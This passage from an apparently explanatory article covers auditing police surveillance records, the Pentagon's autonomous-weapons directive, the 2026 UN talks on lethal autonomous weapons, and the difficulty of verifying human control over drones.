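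The EU's rules would make a scheme like the Croydon trial hard to justify. The trial's fixed cameras scanned everyone who walked past, while the EU's exceptions require a particular person or threat and limits on time and place. The English approach permits far more scanning. Its main advantage is that police forces publish results, such as the number of false alerts, so people can at least argue about whether the scanning is worthwhile.

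### What an inspector can check

An inspector doesn't need to understand the camera's chip to find many kinds of misuse. Most of the evidence is in ordinary records.

| Record | What to compare it with | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Watchlist | The reasons the rules allow for listing someone | A second list on a memory stick |
| Search log | The case file for each stated purpose | A false purpose that cites a real case |
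| Stored faces or number plates | The deadline for deleting them | Copies that someone has exported |
| Purchase contracts | The equipment and functions the force has declared | Free trials and borrowed systems |

A central database is easier to audit than thousands of cameras, but an inspector needs to sample about as many searches as cameras. If 1% of searches are improper, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, because the chance that all 300 are proper is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If 1% of a city's 10,000 cameras secretly kept face templates, the inspector would also need to check about 300 of them for the same chance of finding one.

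Checking search logs takes less work than inspecting cameras. At ten minutes per search, checking 300 log entries against case files would take 50 hours, while visiting 300 cameras at half a day each would take 150 working days. An operator could also put the approved software back on a camera before the visit. Logs cover past behaviour, and a program can search all of them for suspicious patterns, such as an officer who looks up the same car every night.

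Someone outside the police should hold a copy of the log, because the force could edit its own. Devices that work offline need their own logs. When Dorset officers load a watchlist from a memory stick, for instance, the van should record each match and upload the record later. Being easy to audit isn't a good enough reason to build a central database, because misusing one does more damage.

### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

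The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised on 25 January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

The directive doesn't ban these weapons, but it requires that their design let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person doesn't have to approve every target. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing the area, the time and the type of vehicle to attack, then leave the weapon to find a matching target. How much judgment is "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation, so the rule is flexible but hard for an outsider to apply.

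Much of the directive is about buying weapons. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to interfere with it. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. Some weapons are exempt from this review, such as supervised systems that defend a base against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it if the military need is urgent.

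There is little public evidence of how well the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons works. A law passed in December 2024 requires the Pentagon to report to Congress each year on the autonomous weapons it approves and the waivers it grants. But there is no regular public count of the systems that reviewers approved, changed or rejected, so outsiders can't tell whether reviewers stop bad designs or approve nearly everything.

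### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon through added agreements called protocols. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. They last adopted a protocol in 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

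On 29 October 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations on "an instrument" on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Support for a treaty is lower than this vote suggests, because an instrument can be a set of voluntary guidelines. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

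The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do next. A group of seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, also asked for a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons.

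Russia's argument is partly right. Deliberately attacking a civilian petrol station is illegal whether a pilot or a program picks the propane tank as the target. But most of the governments in Geneva replied that the laws of war weren't designed for automated targeting decisions. Existing law sets no clear limit, for example, on how long a weapon may search for targets without supervision.

The talks ended early on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and the members will then decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* quotes a diplomat who took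 some comfort that a protocol "remains a possibility".

The new mandate isn't much stronger than the old one. According to the United Nations (2025), the experts previously had to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". They now have to draft the instrument itself, but they still need consensus and don't know whether it will be binding. Even if they produce a treaty, Russia could block its adoption in 2028 or decline to join.

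### Telling a supervised drone from an autonomous one

The draft *Rolling text* (2025) from the GGE on LAWS describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The word "can" makes compliance harder to check.

Suppose a drone carries a camera, a Jetson module and a radio. Its software finds a truck, sends the picture to an operator and waits for approval. A programmer could remove the approval step by changing a few lines of code, without changing the hardware. A treaty that covers everything the hardware could do after such a change covers nearly every drone that can recognise a target. If the treaty covers only what the installed software does, an inspector has to know which version was running during an attack, and the army can install a different version the night before the attack.

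A drone's parts give some evidence of whether a person supervised it. One with no means of receiving commands can't be supervised after launch, which is why the missing antennas in Zaporizhzhia mattered. But a radio doesn't prove that anyone was using it. The disagreement over whether the V2U had a manual mode shows how hard it is to establish human control, even for investigators who have the wreckage.

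An army could keep a signed record of every approval at the control station, where it would survive the drone's destruction. These records could at least help inspectors identify cases where human supervision was only nominal. For example, an operator who approved 120 targets in an hour had an average of 30 seconds to review each one. But an army could forge the records, and few armies would show an enemy how they choose targets.

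Signed software has similar limits, because attestation could prove that a drone was running an approved program when an inspector checked it, but not what it ran a month later. Inspectors can verify the destruction of a stock of chemical weapons because making more takes materials and a factory, whereas copying a program takes seconds.

Some rules would be easier to check than "a human must decide". For example, a treaty could forbid attack drones that have target recognition but no working radio, or limit how long such a drone can fly. In early 2026 some participants in the UN talks wanted to restore earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability to the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Of these, traceability would help investigators most, because it would give them records to ask for after an attack.

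### Whether rules restrain armies

The case for norms and procurement rules is strongest for an army that wants to follow them. Unlike an inspector, such an army can demand the source code from its supplier and test the drone itself. It could cut the radio link during a trial, put an unapproved decoy in the drone's path and see whether the drone attacks. If it does, the army can refuse to pay. Procurement requirements also reach engineers while they are still designing the weapon, when an approval step or a log is easy to add.

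Treaties can also work without the largest powers. Campaigners against landmines faced a similar deadlock in the CCW in the 1990s, so sympathetic governments negotiated a ban elsewhere. More than 160 countries joined the 1997 treaty, and its members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same if the talks fail in 2028.

But the landmine ban also supports the sceptics. The United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all worried about a Russian attack, decided to leave. Armies may want autonomous weapons even more than mines, because jamming makes piloted drones unreliable and an army that requires human approval for each target may hit fewer targets.

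A treaty would do little to restrain Russia in its present war. Russia opposes any new law, and Ukrainian officials say it has been testing self-targeting drones on civilian objects, which existing law already forbids. Rules could still help investigators build a case against the commanders and suppliers involved, but a court would first need them in custody.
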